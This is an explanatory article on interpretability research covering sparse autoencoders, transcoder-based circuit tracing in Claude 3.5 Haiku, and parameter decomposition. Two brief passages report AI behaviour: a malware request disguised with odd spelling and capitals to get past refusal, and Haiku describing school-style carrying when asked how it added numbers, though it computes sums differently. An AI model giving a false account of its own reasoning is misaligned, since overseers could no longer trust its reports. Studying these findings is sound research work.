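Neel Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that readable neurons would guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. This objection would hold even if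 every percentage in the essay were correct, because someone could know what each neuron does without knowing what combinations of them do.

Goodfire also has money at stake. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, as The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. This is a reason to want replications from people with no stake in the result.

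### What would decide the matter

The evidence so far is mostly about neurons, and superposition could still be common in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons that write to a stream of only 1,600 dimensions. If 70% of them, about 215,000, each have one main meaning, there would be more than 2,000 meanings for 1,600 dimensions even if a hundred neurons shared each one. The meanings would have to overlap, unless many are blends of a smaller set of basic features or the stream never has to keep them all apart in the same layer. Neurons with one main meaning might therefore be a reason to expect superposition in the stream.

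The two explanations predict different results when researchers train a network several times from different random starting weights. If a neuron responds to unrelated features simply because they rarely occur together, the pairings should be largely a matter of chance. Cats might share a neuron with cars in one network and with teapots in the next. If neurons instead pick up new features by generalising from ones they already respond to, the same combinations should recur across networks, and a researcher should be able to watch each new response develop from a related one.

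A second test would trace a feature forward through the network. Supporters of superposition would need to find a feature spread over neurons with unrelated meanings and a later neuron that reads it from that combination, then show that intervening on the combination changes the later neuron as predicted. One such circuit in a modern language model would refute the strongest version of Cammarata's claim, that networks never need a second principle, but it would take many to restore superposition as the main reason neurons are hard to interpret.

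The hardest question to settle is what weak activations mean. Interference should make them meaningless, while Cammarata expects them to reflect related ideas, as when a neuron for the *Titanic* responds faintly to other voyages. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to write down a neuron's description first and then predict its weak activations on new text, with someone else choosing the neurons and passages.

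## Sparse autoencoders and their limits, 2023 to 2025

If a network stores its features as overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing in advance what they represent. A probe can't do this because it needs labelled examples of a property that someone has already thought of. From 2023 the main tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed learning such dictionaries from unlabelled data in 1996.

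### Rebuilding activations from a few features

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature and has a length of 1. The b terms are constants that training adjusts along with the weights. The list f is usually much longer than x. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features for a layer with 512 neurons.

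With so many directions available, there are endless ways to rebuild the same vector. Training therefore minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector is (3, 4). The first two directions rebuild it exactly with activations of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. The third alone also rebuilds it exactly, with an activation of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If this pattern recurs often, a dictionary with a direction for it has a lower loss than one without. The loss does not measure whether a person can understand the features. Researchers hope the features will be understandable because meaningful properties of a text are also rare and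 recurring.

The penalty makes SAEs of this type slightly underestimate how active their features are, an effect researchers call shrinkage. With λ = 1, the loss in the example is lowest when the third feature has an activation of 4.5 instead of 5, because the lower activation adds 0.25 to the error but takes 0.5 off the penalty.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Their encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

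f = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

This also lets researchers choose the number of active features directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. The drawback is that every token gets exactly k features, however simple or complicated it is. JumpReLU, another variant, uses a threshold θ instead:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

If the encoder computes 5, 3, 0.4 and −2 for four features, TopK with k = 2 and JumpReLU with θ = 1 both keep 5 and 3. If it computes 5, 0.6, 0.4 and −2, TopK keeps 5 and 0.6, while JumpReLU keeps only 5. JumpReLU's threshold is harder to train, because a small change to it usually has no effect but occasionally switches a feature on or off. Gao and colleagues found that all the newer designs they tested did better than the original, and that TopK did best overall.

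### From top examples to a name

A trained SAE produces thousands or millions of numbered, unlabeled directions. Researchers name each direction, or feature, by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, as they do with neurons. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, responded to the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa, the Golden Gate Bridge and the Sistine Chapel, so the researchers who found it named it "popular tourist attractions".

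Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features. OpenAI researchers had automated the work for neurons in 2023, and others soon applied their procedure to SAEs:

1. A language model reads passages marked with the feature's activations and writes a short description.
2. The model receives new passages without the activations and predicts them from the description alone.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, which is the feature's score.

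*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports how well written descriptions of the first five features in one dictionary predicted those features' activations. The description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning its predictions were slightly negatively correlated with the feature's actual activations.

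A bad description of a feature can still score well. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scored well, although it also covers every other use of the word. If 1,000 passages contain "stop" and the feature is active in 100 of them, this description matches all 100 but also the 900 in which the feature is inactive, so 90% of its matches are wrong. A test that compares the feature's strongest examples with random text reveals few of these errors, because few random passages contain "stop". The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

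Thorough testing was expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated that predicting 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens would have cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. Researchers have since devised cheaper scores, but *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) traces most of the variance in these scores to choices in the testing pipeline.

### Hopes in 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic started with a one-layer transformer, one of the simplest models they did not understand. They trained SAEs on eight billion of its activation vectors and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features.

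One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it most strongly. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, and when they fixed it at a high value, the model produced Arabic. No single neuron was equivalent to the feature, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

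To find out whether this feature was typical, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He rated several levels of activation separately, so that a neuron could not score well on its strongest examples alone. A score above 8 meant roughly that the explanation was good. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a 0 meant that he could not even guess what the neuron represented.

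Researchers stopped using neurons as their unit of analysis partly because of these ratings, a decision that Cammarata's work now calls into question. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because his claim relies mostly on strong activations, while the Anthropic test gave weak ones equal weight. The test also used a model with only 512 neurons, so its results may not apply well to larger models.

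Cunningham and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their features scored higher for readability than neurons, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, but this advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. When they patched features on sentences like those Wang's team had used, they needed fewer changes to alter the model's answer than with one of the statistical methods.

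In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs would work on a commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text.

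The most convincing example is a feature for errors in computer code. It responded to division by zero and to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same typo in an English sentence. When researchers increased the feature's activation on correct code, the model invented an error message, and when they decreased it on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the fault. These opposite effects show that the feature influenced the model's output and did not merely accompany errors.

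For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended that users with $10 to spend drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and it tended to say it looked like the bridge. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison 2024, *Golden Gate Claude*).

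Anthropic called this a precise, surgical change. But in the published experiment that made the model claim to be the bridge, the researchers set the feature to ten times its highest recorded value. Such an experiment provides little evidence of what the feature does at ordinary levels.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. They also reduced the problem of dead features, which stop activating during training and waste space in the dictionary. About 7% of the features in OpenAI's dictionary were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest. As the OpenAI researchers made their SAEs larger, the reconstruction error fell along a predictable curve, which suggested that more computing power would bring steady progress.

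### What the dictionaries leave out

A larger dictionary leaves a smaller error, but the size of the remaining error depends on how it is measured. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. The reconstruction scored 98.2% on a common scale, where 0% is the result of setting the activations to zero and 100% is the original model. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale, because setting a whole residual stream to zero ruins a model. They therefore also estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstruction, and found that it was about 10% of what was used to train GPT-4.

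In Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Some of the remaining variation may come from features too rare for the SAE to learn. The model could list all the London boroughs, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Learning a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with roughly a billion working features. The researchers thought finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had.

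Rare features cannot fully explain the error. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of it. Larger SAEs also struggled mostly with the same passages as smaller ones. The error therefore has structure that these SAEs fail to capture, and adding features may not remove it.

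### Features that split and features that absorb

The features in a dictionary also depend on its size. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary for Claude became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same effect, which they called feature splitting, with Base64-encoded text. Their smallest dictionary had one Base64 feature and the next had three. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The researchers couldn't explain the third until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to those containing readable text.

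Splitting can be useful, because a small dictionary gives an overview and a larger one adds detail. It becomes a problem when researchers want to know which features the model uses, because the training loss does not identify a correct dictionary size. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild each vector perfectly from a single feature but would reveal nothing.

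The features in large dictionaries are not necessarily the smallest units either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the directions that a first one had found. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Absorption is more serious, because it makes a feature unreliable even when its name looks right. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption*, using the first letters of words, where the correct answer is always known. An SAE for Google's Gemma 2 had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" had absorbed the information about the first letter.

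This lowers the training loss. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, and the vector for the word "short" contains each at a strength of 1. Two separate features rebuild the vector at a penalty of 2λ. One feature pointing halfway between the directions rebuilds it equally well with an activation of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. With TopK, the combined feature uses one of the k places instead of two.

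As a result, a feature can look reliable in its top examples but have unexpected gaps. If a feature for dangerous chemicals did not activate on one particular chemical, anyone using the feature to detect such chemicals would miss that one. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not solve the problem. Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in 2025, reduce it by training small dictionaries inside larger ones and requiring each to reconstruct the activations by itself, so that general features have to keep working. Their overall reconstruction is slightly less accurate, though.

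### Different runs and random networks

If an SAE finds the features that a model uses, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features were shared between SAEs. TopK SAEs varied more between runs than SAEs with the older L1 penalty, even though their reconstructions were better.

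Earlier evidence from Bricken and colleagues had looked better. They compared dictionaries from two separately trained one-layer models and found a median correlation of 0.72 between each feature and its closest match, versus 0.46 for neurons. But a correlation of 0.72 allows for considerable differences, and both models were tiny. Paulo and Belrose's result supports at least their conclusion that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be mistaken for a complete list of the model's features.

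Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic doubt in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, the kind of test that had discredited some saliency maps. These models had learned nothing, yet in many settings the SAE features received automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. The result held for models from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters.

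Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023 by shuffling their model's weights, and had reached a more reassuring conclusion. Most of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The two findings are consistent, because even a random network passes on which token it has just read. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "file" there, and a language model can describe that feature accurately. A high score shows that a description is accurate, but not that the feature reflects anything the model learned. This objection does not apply to the features for errors in code, because the evidence for them includes their effects on the output.

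### Losing to probes and prompts

In early 2025 several groups tested whether SAEs were useful despite their imperfect dictionaries. They compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods usually performed better.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on a few selected SAE features with ordinary probes trained on raw activations, across 113 classification tasks. They included conditions where SAEs ought to help, such as very few examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes won on some tasks. But when the researchers chose whichever available method did best on validation data, adding SAE probes to the options brought no consistent improvement.

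Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in March 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team wanted to detect harmful requests, including types absent from the training data. An ordinary probe did this nearly perfectly. No single SAE feature could separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even in the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new types.

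The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, and this too did worse on new types. The SAE had evidently discarded information that the task required. The training text caused part of the problem, because further training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team decided to give SAEs a lower priority.

AxBench, a benchmark from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tested methods for detecting concepts in two Gemma 2 models and steering the models toward them. For steering, a language model judged whether each answer expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and the combined score ran from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89 on average, and SAE features scored 0.17. On detection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SAEs averaged about 0.70. A direction found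 by subtracting the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it scored 0.94.

However, AxBench chose each SAE feature by its automated description, so a wrong description lowered the method's score. When the researchers instead used labelled examples to pick the feature, the detection score rose to about 0.92. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) showed in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* that some features respond to a concept in the input but hardly affect the output. Leaving those features out made steering two to three times better. Wrong descriptions and badly chosen features therefore explain much of why SAEs did worse than the simple methods, though neither correction made SAEs better than those methods.

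### Finding what nobody was looking for

All these tests began with a concept someone had already named, and the probes also had labelled examples. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that this explains the poor results. A probe trained to detect one concept will usually beat a sparse autoencoder, which has to cover everything, but researchers cannot use the probe to discover new concepts.

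Anthropic's researchers had made much the same case in 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that an SAE is trained once and produces millions of features, while every probe needs its own data. The researchers also built simple probe directions from the same few examples they had used to find features. They could not interpret any of these directions from the passages that activated them most, and most of the directions failed to steer the model. Probes built from so few examples are a weak baseline, however, and later comparisons gave probes more data.

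The better evidence that SAEs can discover things comes from unexpected findings. Anthropic found a feature that distinguishes Base64 strings encoding readable text from other Base64 strings. Nobody there was looking for it, and nobody would have trained a probe to detect it. Even the DeepMind team found that its SAE probes quickly exposed accidental patterns in the training data, because a person can read a short list of features much more easily than a probe with thousands of numbers. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs for the same purpose, but found that simpler methods could achieve similar results.

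Movva, Peng and colleagues tested discovery more systematically in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), asking questions such as what makes readers click on a headline. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selected the features that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model name them. On real data, this produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as other methods. The result supports SAEs as a tool for exploring large collections of text, but it does not show that they reveal how a model reasons, because the researchers did not try to explain the model.

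### How researchers use SAEs in 2026

Researchers still use SAEs, but mostly for narrower purposes than compiling the complete inventory of a model's concepts that seemed possible in 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites studies that use them to investigate how models represent grammar, steer how models follow instructions and make search systems easier to interpret. Another study uses them to stop irrelevant documents from distracting a model that answers questions from retrieved texts. AI agents now also name some of the features that SAEs find.

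Researchers still dispute the quality of SAE features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that many are redundant and that SAE features have hidden polysemanticity, the problem SAEs were supposed to remove. If Shone and Dunlap's results hold up, neurons are also a competitive alternative to SAEs, and they need no extra training.

Even a perfect dictionary would show only which features the activations contain at one point in the model, not how the model computed them from earlier features. To study that computation, researchers developed transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input.

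## Tracing a computation through a large model, from 2025

A transcoder predicts the output of a feed-forward layer as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another back to it. Researchers can compare the direction one feature writes with the direction a later feature reads to calculate how strongly the first drives the second, without following the signal through thousands of neurons.

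Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda built circuits from transcoders in 2024. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the idea into a method for large models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They tested it on a small research model with 18 layers and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

### How to make an attribution graph

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ:

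a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x is the residual stream, a is the list of feature activations, and ŷ is the predicted output of the feed-forward layer. E and D hold the directions that the features read from and write to. As with an SAE, training reduces the prediction error and penalises active features. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.

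Cross-layer transcoders shorten the explanations because their features write to several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1. But this can hide real interactions between features. Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to reinforce each other from layer to layer, which the shorter graph doesn't show.

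With a trained transcoder, researchers analyse one prompt at a time:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and put the transcoder's features in place of its feed-forward layers.
2. They copy the attention shares from the original run and hold them fixed, along with the rescaling factors from layer normalisation.
3. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes". On this prompt, the substitute now gives exactly the same output as the original.
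4. They calculate the effect of every active feature, input token and error node on every later feature and on the output.
5. They prune the graph to the parts that matter most for the output.
6. They change features in the original model and check whether the results match the graph.

The second step makes the fourth one simple. An attention head's shares depend on its input in a complicated way, but once they are fixed, the head only adds up information in set proportions. The effect of feature s on feature t is then a single product:

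effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. A "say a capital" feature contributes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and an error node contributes −0.3, for a total of 3.5. If "say Austin" has a threshold of 2, it is active. Without "Texas", the total would be 1.5 and "say Austin" would be inactive. Researchers can test this prediction.

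Even a short prompt can produce millions of such effects. To prune them, a program ignores their signs and converts the effects on each node into shares that add up to 100%. It then multiplies the shares along every path to the output. If "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to the output, that path counts for 30%. The program keeps the nodes with about 80% of the total influence, which typically removes nine out of ten nodes. The researchers then group similar features by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried worked well enough.

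Some of the tests in the last step are almost certain to pass. The researchers hold the feed-forward outputs fixed in the layers where they intervene, so a feature's direct effects there follow from the same weights that produced the graph. Indirect effects are more informative, and changes in what the model writes are the best evidence.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found signs of both. In their graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both paths lead to "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", without going through "Texas".

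When the researchers inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and identified the features that represented California. Then, on the original Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model's output was "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so the model must be able to look up the capital of whichever state the features represent. Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, but sometimes took a stronger intervention. The experiment doesn't show how much the direct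 connection contributes without an intervention.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to start the next line without a planned rhyme and choose one at the end. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green" from another poem, the last word changed only if they did it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like", which introduces the comparison with a rabbit.

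The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of them. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The features can therefore steer a whole line towards its last word. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack the right features.

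Hanna and Ameisen have since studied rhyme planning using two falsifiable conditions, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). The features must predict the word before the model writes it, and they must causally affect that word.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses only the last digits. It has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which activates features for sums that end in 5. The two paths together give 95.

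When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept its estimate of the sum's rough size. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, so this explanation is not exact. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. Nikankin and colleagues had already described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics" after studying neurons, which makes it less likely that the separate paths are an artefact of transcoders.

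The same last-digit feature is active in texts that don't look like sums. In a list of references, it helped the model work out that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which started around 1960, appeared in 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added the numbers, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had apparently learned to explain addition from human texts, but learned to add in a different way.

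### Refusing or inventing a fact about a person

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it can't find such a person. Lindsey and colleagues traced this to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. Michael Jordan's name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "basketball".

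When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting those features for Jordan sometimes made the model answer with words such as "Hypothetical". Activating the "unknown name" features failed to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, so the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

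The circuit also suggests how some false answers arise. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, even though the model could not name a paper he had written. When the researchers inhibited these features enough, the model declined to answer.

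### How much the graphs leave out

These examples come from the prompts where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

Without the corrections for errors, the substitute for the 18-layer research model had the same most likely next token as the original in only 50% of cases. The test excluded the easiest tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Haiku's transcoder was probably less accurate, since its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

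The corrections make the two models' outputs equal on one prompt, but the models may still compute the answer in different ways. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions, and the differences grew with each layer after that. In another test, on 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The graphs are therefore useful for forming hypotheses about nearby steps but not very reliable for distant ones.

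Fixed attention causes the clearest failures. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt", induction heads help the model predict "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but not that the model found it by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues could explain this matching in 2021, and Ameisen's team concede that their method might look like a step backwards here. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B beside 1945, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The team write that their graphs are "essentially useless" in many such cases.

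Kamath and colleagues extended the method in 2025 to calculate which pairs of features make an attention head attend to a position. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that this explains some attention patterns, but that the resulting circuits are seldom simple because the computation is spread across several heads.

Error nodes can also make a computation impossible to trace. When a request for malware was disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also show only active features, so they miss features that matter because they are switched off, such as "can't answer" in the Jordan example. The researchers found those by comparing two prompts.

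### Open tools and other kinds of models

Anthropic fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed an open-source library for circuit tracing, which Anthropic released. The *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI, an index of Python software, calculates and displays the graphs and lets users change features to test them. On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

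The main obstacle for smaller groups is training the transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a common AI chip, would take about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. *CLT-Forge* (2026), another open library, is meant to make training at this scale easier.

Researchers have also applied the method to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces circuits in Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that processes pictures and text, though human experts still have to work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) studies models that turn noise into a picture step by step. In three models, the main influence on the output moved from the text to the image as the picture formed. The study also used the graphs to choose features for overriding the colours a model tends to give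 objects. These features worked better than ones chosen because they were active together, but in one model they still destroyed a third of the objects.

### Splitting the model's own weights

A transcoder's features are added to the model, so understanding them doesn't show which of the model's own weights perform the computation. Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version of the ablation-based approach. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) judged that version impractical because it required too much compute and was sensitive to its settings, and they developed a better one on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire extended the work to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

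They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads the direction v from its input and writes the direction u. If one part reads (1, 0) and another reads (0, 1), only the first is active on the input (5, 0), so removing the second should not change the output. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A second network estimates how important each part is for each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down, but it also weakens the parts rated unimportant, in many combinations, and penalises any change in the model's output. It uses many combinations because the effects of removing parts can cancel. If one part adds 4 to a score and another subtracts 4, removing both changes nothing, while removing either one changes the score by 4. The 2025 method tried random combinations, and the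 new one also searches for the combinations that change the output most.

About 10,000 parts remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token. With all the parts, the prediction error was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the parts rated above zero, it rose to 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12% of its training. The parts also failed the hardest version of the test, a search for a damaging combination. After 20 steps of searching, the output differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, and after 160 steps it differed by 25.3. Some parts rated unimportant therefore matter a great deal in combination, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance to such a search would not be desirable.

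They also compared their method, parameter decomposition, with transcoders. When each was trained toward its usual goal, parameter decomposition predicted text better with the same number of active parts. It no longer had a clear lead when both were trained toward the same goal, although transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training.

Its advantage is that it can also divide attention layers, which the graphs from *Circuit Tracing* don't explain. Most of the parts in these layers are spread over several heads. Two of these parts together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". A study of one head at a time, like that of the indirect-object circuit, could easily miss such a mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited some weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edits had the effect they expected. This is useful evidence that the parts work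 as described, but it comes from a very small model. Gemma-3-4b-it, which others have traced with transcoders, has about 60 times as many parameters.

### Training a model that is easier to read

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with few connections to avoid having to take apart a tangled one. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, which left about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string.

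For each task, the researchers removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the error below a set limit, replacing each removed part's activation with its average. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the model relied on it.

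The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model writes.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside another list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. In a list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of only 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly write only one. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause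 this error. The researchers could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a related method.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the best models. The researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

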